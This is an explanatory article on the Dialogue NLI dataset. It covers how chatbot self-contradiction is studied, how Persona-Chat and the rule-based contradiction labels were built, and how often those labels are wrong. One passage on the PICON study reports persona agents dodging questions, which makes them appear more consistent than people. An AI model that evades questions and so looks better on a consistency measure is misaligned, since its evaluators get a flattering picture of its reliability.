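# Dialogue NLI: contradiction labels for training consistent chatbots

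## Self-contradiction in chatbots and natural language inference

Dialogue NLI is a dataset of about 340,000 pairs of short English sentences, nearly all of them from a collection of conversations between people playing made-up characters. Each pair is labelled according to whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Choosing between those labels is called natural language inference (NLI). Welleck, Weston and colleagues built the dataset to reduce self-contradiction in chatbots, and described it in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018). They illustrate the problem with an example from *A Neural Conversational Model* (2015), for which Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le of Google trained a neural network on film subtitles and then typed questions to it. The network answered "what is your job?" with "i'm a lawyer" and the next question, "what do you do?", with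 "i'm a doctor".

Self-contradiction in chatbots is hard to remove because each of the two conflicting answers is fine by itself, so a filter for bad grammar or implausible statements would let both through. Dialogue NLI supplies examples of sentences that are acceptable individually but contradict each other. Researchers can train a classifier on these pairs and use it to reject a chatbot's contradictory replies, or they can add the pairs to the chatbot's own training as examples of what not to say.

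*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes these contradictions as jarring and as a reason users stop trusting a bot. In one of the paper's examples, a bot called itself a stay-at-home mom and, when the user asked how many kids it had, replied that it had none yet but planned to marry soon. The largest chatbots of the time, with up to 9.4 billion parameters, still contradicted themselves.

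The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight groups of "persona agents" (language models playing a specified person) for 50 turns each, with follow-up questions that built on earlier answers. They interviewed 63 people the same way. One agent introduced itself as a retired school librarian and also said that it worked at an elementary school in Mississippi. In the worst group, only 54% of answers were free of conflict with earlier ones, compared with 94% for the people. But five of the eight groups contradicted themselves less often than the people did. Evasion probably explains much of that, because an agent that dodges questions makes fewer claims that could conflict. Those five groups gave a substantive answer between 20% and 71% of the time, compared with 86% for the people.

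### What imitation leaves out

Vinyals and Le trained their network on conversations to imitate the actual next reply. The model predicts a reply one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Given the conversation and the reply so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the conversation and the earlier tokens.

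Maximum likelihood training adjusts the model to make the real replies as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising a loss, which for one reply is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far (plus a character description, if there is one), $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the human reply, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens.

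Suppose a speaker has mentioned walking the dogs, the other person asks about pets, and the human reply in the data is "i have two dogs". Say the model gives "i" a probability of 1/2, then "have" 1/4, then "two" 1/8, then "dogs" 1/4. The reply as a whole has probability 1/256, about 0.4%, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 256, about 5.55. Longer replies nearly always have a higher loss, so researchers usually report perplexity instead, which averages the loss over the tokens and undoes the logarithm:

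$$\text{perplexity} = \exp(\mathcal{L}/T)$$

For this reply, the perplexity is $\exp(5.55/4) \approx 4$, so the model's average uncertainty at each step was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. Vinyals and Le's subtitle model had a perplexity of 17 on subtitles outside its training data, compared with 28 for an older kind of model that uses only the previous four words.

The reply "i have no dogs", from the same speaker, doesn't appear in the formula. Training does lower its probability a little, because the probabilities of all the tokens that could follow "i have" add up to one, and raising "two" leaves less for the rest. But the rest includes "three", "some" and "a", which would all have been harmless, and the loss treats "no" the same way. With enough conversations, a model might learn that people rarely deny owning dogs they have just been walking. It would have to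 infer this from the absence of such denials, since no training example marks them as wrong.

That inference went badly in one direct test. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) measured how surprising the second sentence of a Dialogue NLI pair was, after the first, to a chatbot trained by maximum likelihood. The chatbot had a perplexity of 11.4 on ordinary conversation, as good as the best systems of the day. Contradicting sentences had an average perplexity of 12.5 and neutral ones 36.7, so contradictions were much less surprising to the model than harmless remarks.

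That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a neutral sentence is often about another subject and should be surprising. A fairer comparison uses sentences that express the same fact as the first sentence but come from a different conversation. Those had a perplexity of 17.5, still higher than the contradictions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way a contradiction tends to repeat most of the sentence it contradicts, so the model finds it likely despite the conflict. After a speaker said they did not like running, the model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9.

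Vinyals and Le had expected this kind of problem. They pointed out that people talk to exchange information over a whole conversation, and that predicting the next step does not capture this. Their data made the problem worse, because film subtitles come from thousands of characters, including lawyers and doctors, and a model trained on all of them together learns a sort of average speaker with no fixed biography.

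According to *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), present-day language models are trained on outputs marked as false, unsafe or low-quality only in the final stage of training, after a long period of pure imitation. Imitation alone still works less well as a conversation gets longer. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to play characters by imitation and scored how well its replies fitted the character's profile. The score fell from 82 at 10 turns to 60 at 60 turns. They explain that the model trains on other people's text but in use has to continue from its own, so one reply out of character becomes part of the context for all later ones.

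### Persona-Chat

One response to the average-speaker problem is to give the chatbot a biography. *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (Zhang, Dinan and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Persona-Chat dataset for this purpose, and the sentences in Dialogue NLI come from that dataset.

Zhang and colleagues hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. One set of workers wrote 1,155 personas, each describing an invented character in five sentences of at most 15 words, with no real personal information. Each worker first saw a single example, a vegetarian who likes swimming and has a new job in advertising design. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020) report that the finished personas have four or five sentences each, while Zhang and colleagues report "at least 5".

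For the conversations, Zhang and colleagues paired workers at random, handed each of them a different persona, and asked them to chat naturally and get to know each other. In an early trial the workers talked about themselves too much, so the instructions also told them to ask questions as well as answer them. Messages could have at most 15 words. Each worker had to take at least six to eight turns, and a simple text-matching program returned an error to anyone who copied their persona sentences into the chat. The result was 10,907 dialogues with 162,064 utterances, an utterance being one turn by one speaker. (Song and colleagues report slightly higher totals for their copy, 10,981 and 164,356.)

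In an invented example, one worker receives the persona "i am a nurse. i have two dogs. i love country music. i grew up in ohio. i hate flying." The other gets the persona of a school bus driver who plays the drums. The nurse opens with "hi! i just got off a night shift at the hospital." The driver answers "i know the feeling, my route starts at six. any plans for the weekend?" and the nurse says "walking my dogs, then a johnny cash tribute show. do you like music?" Because of the ban on copying, the workers express their personas indirectly. The nurse never uses the word "nurse", and a reader has to know who Johnny Cash was to connect the show with country music. A program that checks the conversation against the persona has to make the same connections.

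Persona-Chat became a standard benchmark through ConvAI2, a chatbot competition at the 2018 NeurIPS machine learning conference. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes the competition. The original test set was already public, so the organisers collected a hidden one with 100 new personas and 1,015 dialogues. Papers often name ConvAI2 as their dataset. Its training set lists 17,878 dialogues, exactly twice the 8,939 left in Persona-Chat after removing the validation and test dialogues, so the organisers apparently counted each conversation once per speaker.

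The competition also showed the limits of perplexity as a measure of chatbot quality. The Hugging Face team had by far the lowest perplexity, 16.28 against 29.01 for the next best team, but human judges gave the grand prize to Lost in Conversation. Dinan and colleagues concluded that future systems needed measures of behaviour over a whole conversation, including consistency.

A persona gives a model something to be consistent with, but in the training formula it is only more text in $x$, and the loss has no term for contradiction. Song and colleagues partly attribute the remaining inconsistency to this. In their example, a character who drives a 2015 Honda Civic responds to a remark about the cost of parking with a natural-sounding reply that they have no car and use a bike.

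### Natural language inference

An NLI system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels. With "i have two dogs" as the premise:

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| i have pets. | entailment | if the premise is true, this is true as well |
| i love country music. | neutral | the premise doesn't settle it |
| i have never owned an animal. | contradiction | if the premise is true, this is false |

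Two large general datasets existed before Dialogue NLI. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 sentence pairs. Workers saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI, or MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 pairs built in much the same way from ten kinds of speech and writing, including telephone calls and government reports.

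Bowman and colleagues needed a single right label for every pair, so they tied both sentences to one photographed scene. In their example, one report places a sinking boat in the Pacific and another places a sinking boat in the Atlantic. The reports contradict each other if they are about the same boat, and otherwise they are neutral. In a conversation, two sentences that begin with "i" and come from the same speaker are at least about the same person, but they may be about different occasions. For example, "i had eggs for breakfast" and "i had toast for breakfast" may describe different mornings.

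Training on SNLI transfers poorly to chatbot dialogue. Welleck and colleagues found that a standard classifier of the time, trained on SNLI, correctly labelled 47% of their human-checked dialogue pairs, compared with 35% for always giving the most common label. The same classifier reached 90% after training on Dialogue NLI. They attribute the gap to the difference between SNLI's photo captions and conversation. Some of it may also come from their definition of contradiction, which is looser than a logician's. They count two sentences as contradictory if the same character would be unlikely to say both. Under this definition, being a lawyer contradicts being a doctor, although a few people are both, and looking forward to a basketball game contradicts disliking sporting events.

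### Persona contradictions and self-contradictions

A chatbot makes a persona contradiction when it says something that conflicts with one of its persona sentences, as the Honda driver does. It makes a self-contradiction when it says something that conflicts with what it said earlier in the conversation. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, give the example of a system that says it has three cats and, when the user asks how many, says it doesn't have cats. A chatbot can contradict itself even without a persona. Vinyals and Le's network had none, and its claims to be a lawyer and a doctor conflict only with each other.

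A chatbot with a persona can also make one kind of contradiction without the other. If the nurse from the sample opens with "i've never set foot in a hospital", that contradicts only the persona. If the nurse says "my sister lives next door" and later "i'm an only child", the second line contradicts the first but not the persona, which doesn't mention siblings.

Welleck and colleagues reduce persona contradiction and self-contradiction to the same test. The persona sentences are $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the speaker's earlier utterances are $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and the new utterance is $u$. An NLI classifier is a function $f$ that takes two sentences and returns entailment, neutral or contradiction. The new utterance is a persona contradiction if $f(u, p_k)$ is contradiction for any persona sentence, and a self-contradiction if $f(u_i, u)$ is contradiction for any earlier utterance. With five persona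 sentences and six earlier utterances, the classifier checks eleven pairs. The test assumes that every contradiction can be found within a single pair.

Dziri and colleagues instead use the conversation history as the premise and the new reply as the hypothesis. This keeps context that an isolated pair of utterances lacks, such as the question that a short "no, never" was answering. Nie and colleagues compared the two approaches. They found that the pairwise one, which checks the last utterance against each of the speaker's earlier ones and keeps the highest contradiction score, worked better on conversations with real bots. This method also identifies which earlier statement the reply conflicts with.

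Most pairs in Dialogue NLI match an utterance with a persona sentence, or one persona sentence with another. Welleck and colleagues also released pairs of two utterances but did not use them in their own experiments. The dataset therefore bears most directly on persona contradictions, although its motivating example, the lawyer and the doctor, is a self-contradiction. The labels for the several hundred thousand training pairs follow by rule from short records of the fact in each sentence, such as (i, have_pet, dog), and no one judged the pairs individually.

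## How the Dialogue NLI labels were made

People wrote the sentences in Dialogue NLI, though a program changed a number in some of them. Welleck and colleagues had crowdworkers read the persona sentences and record the main fact in each one. A program then identified utterances that mentioned the same facts, paired sentences, and labelled each pair by comparing the two facts. Annotating 10,832 persona sentences yielded 343,110 labelled pairs, about 32 for each annotated sentence. But one wrong annotation affects every pair in which the sentence appears.

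### Recording the facts

Each recorded fact is a triple $(e_1, r, e_2)$, made up of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (i, have_pet, dog).

To produce a triple, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk read the sentence and chose a relation from a drop-down menu. The menu had 59 relations for work, education, family, possessions, appearance and so on, including 27 for liking, disliking or having a favourite. The worker then chose the subject and the object from further menus, which offered only suitable kinds of thing (for have_pet, a person and an animal). Another menu added a number where the sentence had one, so that three sisters went into the triple as "3 sister". Workers could type anything missing from the menus into a text box. One object in the released data, presumably typed into that box, is "spend time signing a lot of petitions and donate to animal rights groups", which is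 so specific that it is unlikely to match any other sentence.

Each persona sentence received one triple, even if it contained several facts. In the Hugging Face copy of the dataset, "i love tacos but hate spaghetti" has the triple (i, like_food, taco), so the dislike of spaghetti doesn't affect the labels. A triple's subject can be someone other than the speaker. For example, "my dad is a priest" has the triple (my father, has_profession, priest).

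The figure of 10,832 is about twice the number of sentences in the original personas, probably because Zhang and colleagues also had workers reword the personas to make it harder for a model to succeed by matching words. The rewordings would explain some odd phrasing in Dialogue NLI, such as "height is missing from my stature" for being short. They are useful here because they supply many differently worded sentences with the same triple.

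None of the 59 relations covers not having something, so Welleck and colleagues used a program rather than human annotation to create not_have triples. The program searches a sentence's grammatical structure for a pattern that expresses not having something. For example, it extracts (i, not_have, dog) from "i do not have any pet dogs".

### Matching utterances to the facts

Welleck and colleagues assigned triples to the utterances automatically. (Li and colleagues later summarised the process as crowdworkers labelling utterances, but the workers labelled only persona sentences.) For each persona sentence $p$, the program went through all the utterances by speakers who had $p$ in their persona. An utterance $u$ received the triple of $p$ if it met either of two conditions:

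- the object of the triple appeared somewhere in $u$ as a string of letters, or
- the word similarity between $u$ and $p$ was at least 0.9.

The similarity measure uses GloVe vectors, a published table that represents each word by a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that occur in similar contexts. The program averaged the vectors of all the words in a sentence, giving more weight to words that are rare across the collection (a scheme called TF-IDF), and then took the cosine of the angle between the two averages:

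$$v(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{w \in s} \text{tfidf}(w)\, g(w), \qquad \text{sim}(u,p) = \frac{v(u)\cdot v(p)}{\lVert v(u)\rVert\,\lVert v(p)\rVert}$$

Here $g(w)$ is the GloVe vector of word $w$ and $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence. A cosine of 1 means the two averages point in the same direction, and 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Averaging discards word order, so the measure mainly picks up utterances that use nearly the same words as the persona sentence.

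The nurse in the invented conversation mentions "walking my dogs, then a johnny cash tribute show". If the worker had recorded the pet as "dog", this utterance would receive the triple (i, have_pet, dog), because the letters "dog" occur in "dogs". With "2 dog" as the object, the utterance wouldn't match. It also wouldn't receive the triple for the nurse's love of country music, because it doesn't contain the word "country".

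String matching can also attach a fact to an utterance that only mentions the object. In one training pair on Hugging Face, the utterance "oh you make pizza. i would like to work there." has a triple giving pizza as the speaker's favourite food. Such cases are less harmful than they look because the search covered only speakers with the matching persona. This speaker's character probably did love pizza, although the utterance doesn't say so.

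### Rules for entailment and neutral pairs

Once the sentences had triples, the program grouped them by triple and applied seven rules. One rule produced entailment pairs, three produced neutral pairs and three produced contradictions.

**Shared triple (entailment).** Two different sentences with the same triple form an entailment pair. For example, a speaker's mention of focusing "for my chess tournaments" and the persona sentence "i like to play chess" both have the triple (i, like_activity, chess). The rule ignores the order of the sentences, even though entailment has a direction in ordinary logic. Playing in chess tournaments suggests liking chess, but liking chess doesn't imply playing in tournaments.

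Li and colleagues, including Welleck, later described entailment pairs as noisier when only the triple connects the two sentences and they don't appear together in a dialogue.

**Miscellaneous utterance (neutral).** An utterance without any triple is labelled neutral towards a persona sentence. Many such utterances are greetings or small talk, such as "how are you today?" paired with "i drink espresso". The rule is reliable only if the matching step found every relevant fact, which it didn't always do. In the data on Hugging Face, the utterance "have you ever ridden a horse? i am all about them." has no triple and is labelled neutral towards "i love horses". The recorded object is "horses", but the utterance contains only "horse".

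**Persona pairing (neutral).** The sentences in a persona usually neither repeat nor contradict each other, because a worker wrote them to describe a single believable character. If two of them have different triples, the program treats the two facts as unrelated. It then pairs every sentence that has the first triple with every sentence that has the second, including sentences from other personas and conversations. For example, one pair in the paper matches a sentence about loving Spain with "i think i will retire in a few years".

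**Independent relations (neutral).** Welleck and colleagues treated some relations as independent, mostly those for having different kinds of things. Owning a vehicle doesn't show whether someone has pets, so "my vehicle is older model car" and "i have pets" are neutral. They also treated having something general as neutral towards not having a specific kind of it. For example, "i have a sibling" is neutral towards "i do not have a sister", since the sibling could be a brother. They wrote equivalent rules pairing pets or animals with dogs or cats, children with sons or daughters, and vehicles with cars or trucks.

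### Rules for contradictions

**Relation swap.** Two triples contradict each other if they have the same subject and the same object but opposed relations. The opposed relations are:

- any kind of liking, or any kind of favourite, and disliking
- any kind of having, owning, or having something as a hobby, and not having

For example, "i really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" has the triple (i, dislike, cooking). It contradicts "i like to cook with food i grow in my garden", which has (i, like_activity, cooking), and this kind of contradiction is the closest to a plain denial.

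The released data go slightly beyond the rule stated in the paper. In a contradiction pair on Hugging Face, one speaker cannot have pets because of allergies and another has two dogs. The objects, "pet" and "2 dog", are not identical, but someone without pets can't have dogs. The reverse case, having a pet but no dog, is the neutral one described above.

**Entity swap.** For 26 relations, Welleck and colleagues assumed that a speaker has only one answer. Two triples with the same subject and the same relation then contradict each other whenever their objects differ. These are the 26 relations:

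- *Work:* profession, previous profession, employing company, other employer or workplace, employment status, and job wanted.
- *Education:* school attended, and school status (such as student or graduate).
- *Home and origins:* place of origin, nationality, and the city, state or country of residence.
- *Personal status:* gender and marital status.
- *Favourites:* animal, book, colour, drink, food, hobby, film, kind of music, musician or band, place, season, television show, and sport.

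Liking isn't on the list, because somebody can like both chess and football, and neither is having a pet. For most of the listed relations, it's reasonable to assume a single answer, since people have one place of origin and one favourite colour. The assumption is doubtful for a few, because most adults have attended more than one school and many have had several previous jobs. Under the rule, having been a mechanic for a few years contradicts having been a pilot a long time ago, and the training set contains that pair. Age isn't on the list, although a speaker has only one, so contradictory ages can come only from the rule for changed numbers.

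Traits and physical attributes needed different treatment, because one person can be short, friendly and athletic at once. For these, the program swapped only opposites. It took pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that records such relations between words. Welleck and colleagues added some pairs by hand:

- blonde and brunette
- large and tiny
- carnivore or omnivore, and vegan or vegetarian
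- depressed, and happy or cheerful
- clean and dirty

The paper's example of an attribute swap pairs "height is missing from my stature" with "i am 7 foot tall".

Relation swaps and entity swaps both require the two sentences to have the same subject. Under these rules, "My dad is a mechanic" contradicts "My dad is a priest" but not "I am a priest."

**Changed number.** The program looked for sentences containing a number that also appeared in their triple. It replaced the number with a different random whole number, written in digits or words, and paired the original sentence with the altered copy. For example, "i have a brother and 3 sisters" became "i have a brother and four sisters". These altered copies are the only sentences in the dataset that no person wrote. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the number, so a classifier can recognise this type of pair from that pattern.

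### One persona sentence from start to finish

For the persona sentence "i work as an accountant", a crowdworker chose "i" as the subject, has_profession as the relation and "accountant" as the object, giving the triple (i, has_profession, accountant).

Next, the program searched for utterances that should get the same triple. One speaker said "what do you do for work? i am an accountant." This utterance contains the triple's object, "accountant", so it belongs in the accountant group. The speaker's persona didn't need to include this exact persona sentence, because all sentences with the same triple go in one group, whichever persona they came from.

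The program could now form pairs:

| Paired with | Its triple | Rule | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| what do you do for work? i am an accountant. | (i, has_profession, accountant) | shared triple | entailment |
| i also love to paint. just painted my kitchen blue. | (i, like_general, blue) | persona pairing | neutral |
| i am a truck driver. | (i, has_profession, truck driver) | entity swap | contradiction |

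The neutral pair and the contradiction are real training pairs, with the utterance about the kitchen shortened by a few words. For the entailment, the training data pair the same utterance with "i am an accountant", but the rule applies equally to "i work as an accountant".

The kitchen pair shows that the two sentences in a pair can have very different origins. Persona pairing could only produce it if some persona had one sentence with the accountant triple and another with the triple for liking blue, though those sentences could have been worded quite differently. The kitchen utterance qualifies because it has the triple for liking blue, most likely because it contains the word "blue".

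Neither a relation swap nor a changed number can produce a contradiction for this sentence, because has_profession has no opposed relation on the list and the sentence has no number. Its contradictions must therefore all come from entity swaps, and one is available for every sentence in which someone has a different job. The program compares objects as text, so even closely related jobs count as different. For example, another speaker's triple has the object "freelance accountant", and under the rule as written, being a freelance accountant would contradict being an accountant.

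Welleck and colleagues also tested how completely the triples determine the labels. They trained one of their classifiers on the triples instead of the sentences, and it labelled 99.46% of the test pairs correctly. The same kind of classifier trained on the sentences labelled 88.20% correctly. A classifier that reads the sentences has to, in effect, work out their triples.

### What the training set contains

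The training set has 310,110 pairs:

| Label | Rule | Utterance and persona sentence | Two persona sentences | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | shared triple | 43,000 | 57,000 | 100,000 |
| Neutral | miscellaneous utterance | 50,000 | none | 50,000 |
| Neutral | persona pairing | 20,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Neutral | independent relations | 20,000 | none | 20,000 |
| Contradiction | relation swap | 19,116 | 2,600 | 21,716 |
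| Contradiction | entity swap | 47,194 | 31,200 | 78,394 |
| Contradiction | changed number | mixed | mixed | 10,000 |

The three labels are nearly balanced, with 100,000 entailment pairs, 100,000 neutral pairs and 110,110 contradictions. The balance and the round figures suggest that Welleck and colleagues drew a set number of pairs from a much larger supply. The number of possible pairs rises quickly with the size of a group, so 100 sentences with the same triple give 4,950 entailment pairs.

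Entity swaps account for 71% of the contradictions and a quarter of the whole training set. Among about 500 training pairs shown in Hugging Face's *dialogue nli*, roughly 120 are entity swaps, and about two thirds of those pair two different jobs or workplaces. Relation swaps, such as liking and disliking the same thing, make up 7% of the training set. Dialogue NLI therefore has far more training examples in which a speaker claims two different jobs, such as soldier and chef, than examples in which a speaker directly denies an earlier statement.

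The mixture is different in the validation set, which researchers use to compare models during development, and in the test set. Each has 16,500 pairs. Entity swaps make up 89% of the contradictions in the validation set and 74% in the test set. Only 99 contradictions in the validation set come from relation swaps, so a classifier could get all of those wrong and lose just 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

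About 64% of the training pairs consist of an utterance and a persona sentence, and another 33% consist of two persona sentences. Human annotators normally supplied both triples for the second type, which has the advantage of avoiding the automatic matching of utterances. However, these pairs are less like conversation, because the persona sentences were not spoken in a dialogue. The remaining 3% were made by changing numbers, and they include pairs of both types as well as pairs of two utterances.

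The pairs of two utterances are in their own training, validation and test files. Their labels depend more on the automatic steps, because the program normally assigned both triples. When a pair combines an utterance with a persona sentence, a worker has read at least one of the two and recorded its fact.

Every pair in the files comes with its two triples and a code for its type, so researchers can see why a pair has its label or leave out the pairs that one rule produced. The release also includes a version of the test set whose labels crowdworkers checked, and three sets built from the same triples for testing chatbots.

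## How often the labels are wrong or arguable

A program computed the labels in Dialogue NLI, so Welleck and colleagues asked people to check some of them. Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 16,500 pairs in the test set. A pair went into a checked version, called Test Gold, if at least two of the three chose the label the program computed. The workers confirmed 12,376 pairs, or 75%. Three people choosing labels at random would have confirmed about 26%.

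Contradictions, the main reason for building the dataset, did worst. The workers confirmed 4,327 of 5,400 entailment pairs (80%), 4,008 of 5,400 neutral pairs (74%) and 4,041 of 5,700 contradictions (71%). The rates vary more between the rules that produced the labels:

| Label | Rule | Type of pair | Test pairs | Confirmed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | shared triple | utterance and persona sentence | 4,500 | 3,712 | 82% |
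| Entailment | shared triple | two persona sentences | 900 | 615 | 68% |
| Neutral | miscellaneous utterance | utterance and persona sentence | 3,000 | 2,282 | 76% |
| Neutral | persona pairing | utterance and persona sentence | 2,000 | 1,466 | 73% |
| Neutral | independent relations | utterance and persona sentence | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| Contradiction | relation swap | utterance and persona sentence | 422 | 279 | 66% |
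| Contradiction | relation swap | two persona sentences | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| Contradiction | entity swap | utterance and persona sentence | 3,400 | 2,246 | 66% |
| Contradiction | entity swap | two persona sentences | 828 | 591 | 71% |
| Contradiction | changed number | mixed | 1,000 | 881 | 88% |

Changed numbers probably do well because the program created the conflict itself.

More surprisingly, workers confirmed only 66% of the relation swaps between an utterance and a persona sentence, even though these pairs set liking something against disliking it, which should be easy to recognise. They confirmed 88% when both sentences came from personas, although there were only 50 such pairs. Faulty matching of facts to utterances therefore probably explains many of the rejected swaps.

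It explains less for entity swaps, where the rate rises only from 66% to 71% when both sentences come from personas. The more likely cause there is the assumption that a speaker has just one job, one favourite food and so on.

Nobody filtered the training labels this way. If each type of training pair passed at the same rate as in the test set, workers would confirm about 72% of the 310,110 pairs and reject about 85,000.

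### Disagreement and error

A rejected label isn't necessarily wrong. If each of the three workers independently recognises a correct label 80% of the time, at least two will agree with it with probability $0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$, so the check would reject about 10% of correct labels. Some wrong labels will also get through. Welleck and colleagues report how many pairs passed but not which labels the workers chose for the others, so readers can't tell from the totals whether all three workers agreed on a different label or each chose a different one.

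Some pairs may have no single right label. The ChaosNLI dataset measures how much people disagree about labels. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), 100 people labelled each ChaosNLI pair, and the pairs come from older collections such as SNLI and MultiNLI. With 100 answers, a researcher can distinguish a pair that nearly everyone reads the same way from one that divides people 60 to 40, while three answers give only a rough idea of the split.

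Nie and colleagues tried to avoid arguable cases when they built DECODE, a later dataset of dialogues in which people deliberately wrote a contradicting last turn. They had three other people check the contradictions, and for the validation and test sets they kept only those on which all three agreed, a stricter standard than two out of three.

### What counts as a contradiction

Many disputes probably result from the broad definition of contradiction, which covers any two utterances "not likely to be said by the same persona". Contradiction therefore depends on probability, and the labelling rules have to specify in advance which combinations are improbable enough to count.

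The contradiction label is reasonable for the lawyer and doctor pair, because a chatbot that states one profession and then the other is almost certainly failing to keep a consistent persona. But a crowdworker using the strict meaning of "contradiction" could fairly label the pair neutral.

The contradiction label is more doubtful when two sentences name different favourite foods. The word "favourite" suggests that there is only one, but people use it loosely, and someone could easily call both pizza and sushi a favourite in the same conversation. The label depends heavily on that word, because no rule makes liking pizza contradict liking sushi. In *Extracting and Inferring Personal Attributes from Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reused the triples to train a model that extracts personal facts from sentences. They merged liking a food with having it as a favourite because the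 two relations have similar meanings, although in Dialogue NLI the difference can change a pair's label from neutral to contradiction.

No rule labels a past job and a present job as a contradiction, which is sensible, since a former nurse can drive a school bus. But two different past jobs do count as a contradiction, even though it is normal to have had several.

Other labels look wrong even under the broad definition. *Building Persona Consistent Dialogue Agents with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Shea and Yu, 2023) turns Dialogue NLI pairs into training examples for a chatbot, with a reward of 1 for an entailing reply and −1 for a contradicting one. In one example, the persona includes "i was born in london", and a reply that includes "i grew up in a very small town" gets −1. Both sentences presumably have the relation for place of origin, with different objects, which is enough for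 an entity swap to label them a contradiction. But many people are born in a city and grow up somewhere smaller, and nothing else in this persona makes that unlikely.

Shea and Yu describe their rewards as human-annotated, in contrast to noisy rewards from a classifier, but people annotated only the facts recorded for persona sentences. The judgment that London and a small town are incompatible came from a rule.

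Entailment labels in Dialogue NLI are loose as well, and often mean only that two sentences are about the same fact. *Getting To Know You* (2019), another paper on extracting facts about speakers, illustrates the label with the persona sentence "I like to dance at the club" and the utterance "I just got back from the club." The two fit together, but somebody can visit a club without dancing. This looseness is harmless in a chatbot's reply, since the reply still suits the character.

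### What a triple leaves out

Because each persona sentence has just one triple, the rules can't use anything in the sentence that doesn't fit into it.

Labels can be wrong when a sentence contains several facts, because only the recorded fact determines the label. The utterance "i am from italy. i love the early mornings." forms an entailment pair with "i like getting up bright and early", and the label doesn't depend on the mention of Italy. The pair would still be labelled entailment if the second sentence also mentioned a childhood in Norway, as long as its recorded fact was about mornings. Shea and Yu had this problem with longer persona sentences, whose triples didn't capture everything relevant to the label, so they used a separate NLI classifier to filter their examples further.

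A short sentence can also imply more than one fact. In *PAED*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who walks their own dogs every day and occasionally takes the neighbours' dogs out too. The obvious triple is about having dogs, but the sentence also implies liking them. The researchers had no satisfactory scheme for recording such implied facts.

**Time.** Apart from a relation for previous professions, the scheme includes little about when something was true. Utterances about wanting a job and having it get different relations, and no rule labels the pair a contradiction. DeLucia, Zhao and colleagues (2024) made the opposite choice in *Using Natural Language Inference to Improve Persona Extraction from Dialogue in a New Domain*, when they judged facts extracted from fantasy role-play. If a character's description said "I am a pirate", they counted wanting to be a pirate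 as a contradiction, because the character already was one.

Some statements also stop being true during a conversation. In *I hea- umm think that's what they say*, Ek, Noble and colleagues built an NLI dataset from transcripts of spontaneous speech and tied each label to a particular moment. In one of their dialogues, "they are talking about wine" is an entailment until the speakers move on to saunas, when it becomes a contradiction. Dialogue NLI doesn't tie its pairs to a moment. That matters little for statements about a birthplace, but "i'm hungry" and "i just had a huge dinner" may both be true an hour apart.

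A triple can't record that a speaker is joking, wishing or imagining, so "i'm married to my job" could end up with the same triple as "i'm married". In Shea and Yu's example, the reply about the small town also includes a wish for a big family. A program that looks for the words "big family" can't distinguish that wish from a statement about the speaker's actual relatives.

**Conflicts between three or more sentences.** Welleck and colleagues knowingly leave out contradictions that take more than two sentences to express. Suppose a chatbot says the following over a conversation:

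- i have three children.
- both my sons are at college.
- my two daughters are still at school.

Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't, because two sons and two daughters make four children. A classifier that checks pairs could label every pair correctly and still miss the contradiction.

Even a conflict between two people's accounts of one event may depend on the turns between those accounts. In one dialogue from Ek and colleagues, someone turns down a birthday card by saying "no don't bother" five turns after the card came up, and the reply means very little without those turns. Collecting such examples was slow. Ek and colleagues asked people to write statements about whole stretches of dialogue, but Mechanical Turk workers struggled, and the researchers checked all the workers' answers by hand to select the reasonable ones. The result was about 14,000 labelled statements,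 compared with the 343,110 pairs that rules produced for Dialogue NLI.

### What classifiers learned from the labels

Welleck and colleagues trained two kinds of classifier on the dataset. InferSent turns each sentence into a list of numbers separately and then compares the lists, while ESIM compares the individual words of the two sentences. The researchers reported accuracy on the full test set and on the pairs that workers confirmed, so we can calculate accuracy on the 4,124 pairs that workers rejected. ESIM matched about 14,553 computed labels in the full test set and about 11,442 among the confirmed pairs, so it matched about 3,111 among the rejected pairs.

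| Classifier | Full test set | Confirmed pairs | Rejected pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM | 88.2% | 92.5% | 75% |
| InferSent | 85.7% | 90.0% | 73% |
| InferSent, hypothesis only | 57.2% | 51.5% | 74% |
| InferSent, trained on SNLI | 46.4% | 47.0% | 44% |
| ESIM, given the triples | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99% |
| Commonest label in each set | 34.5% | 35.0% | 40% |

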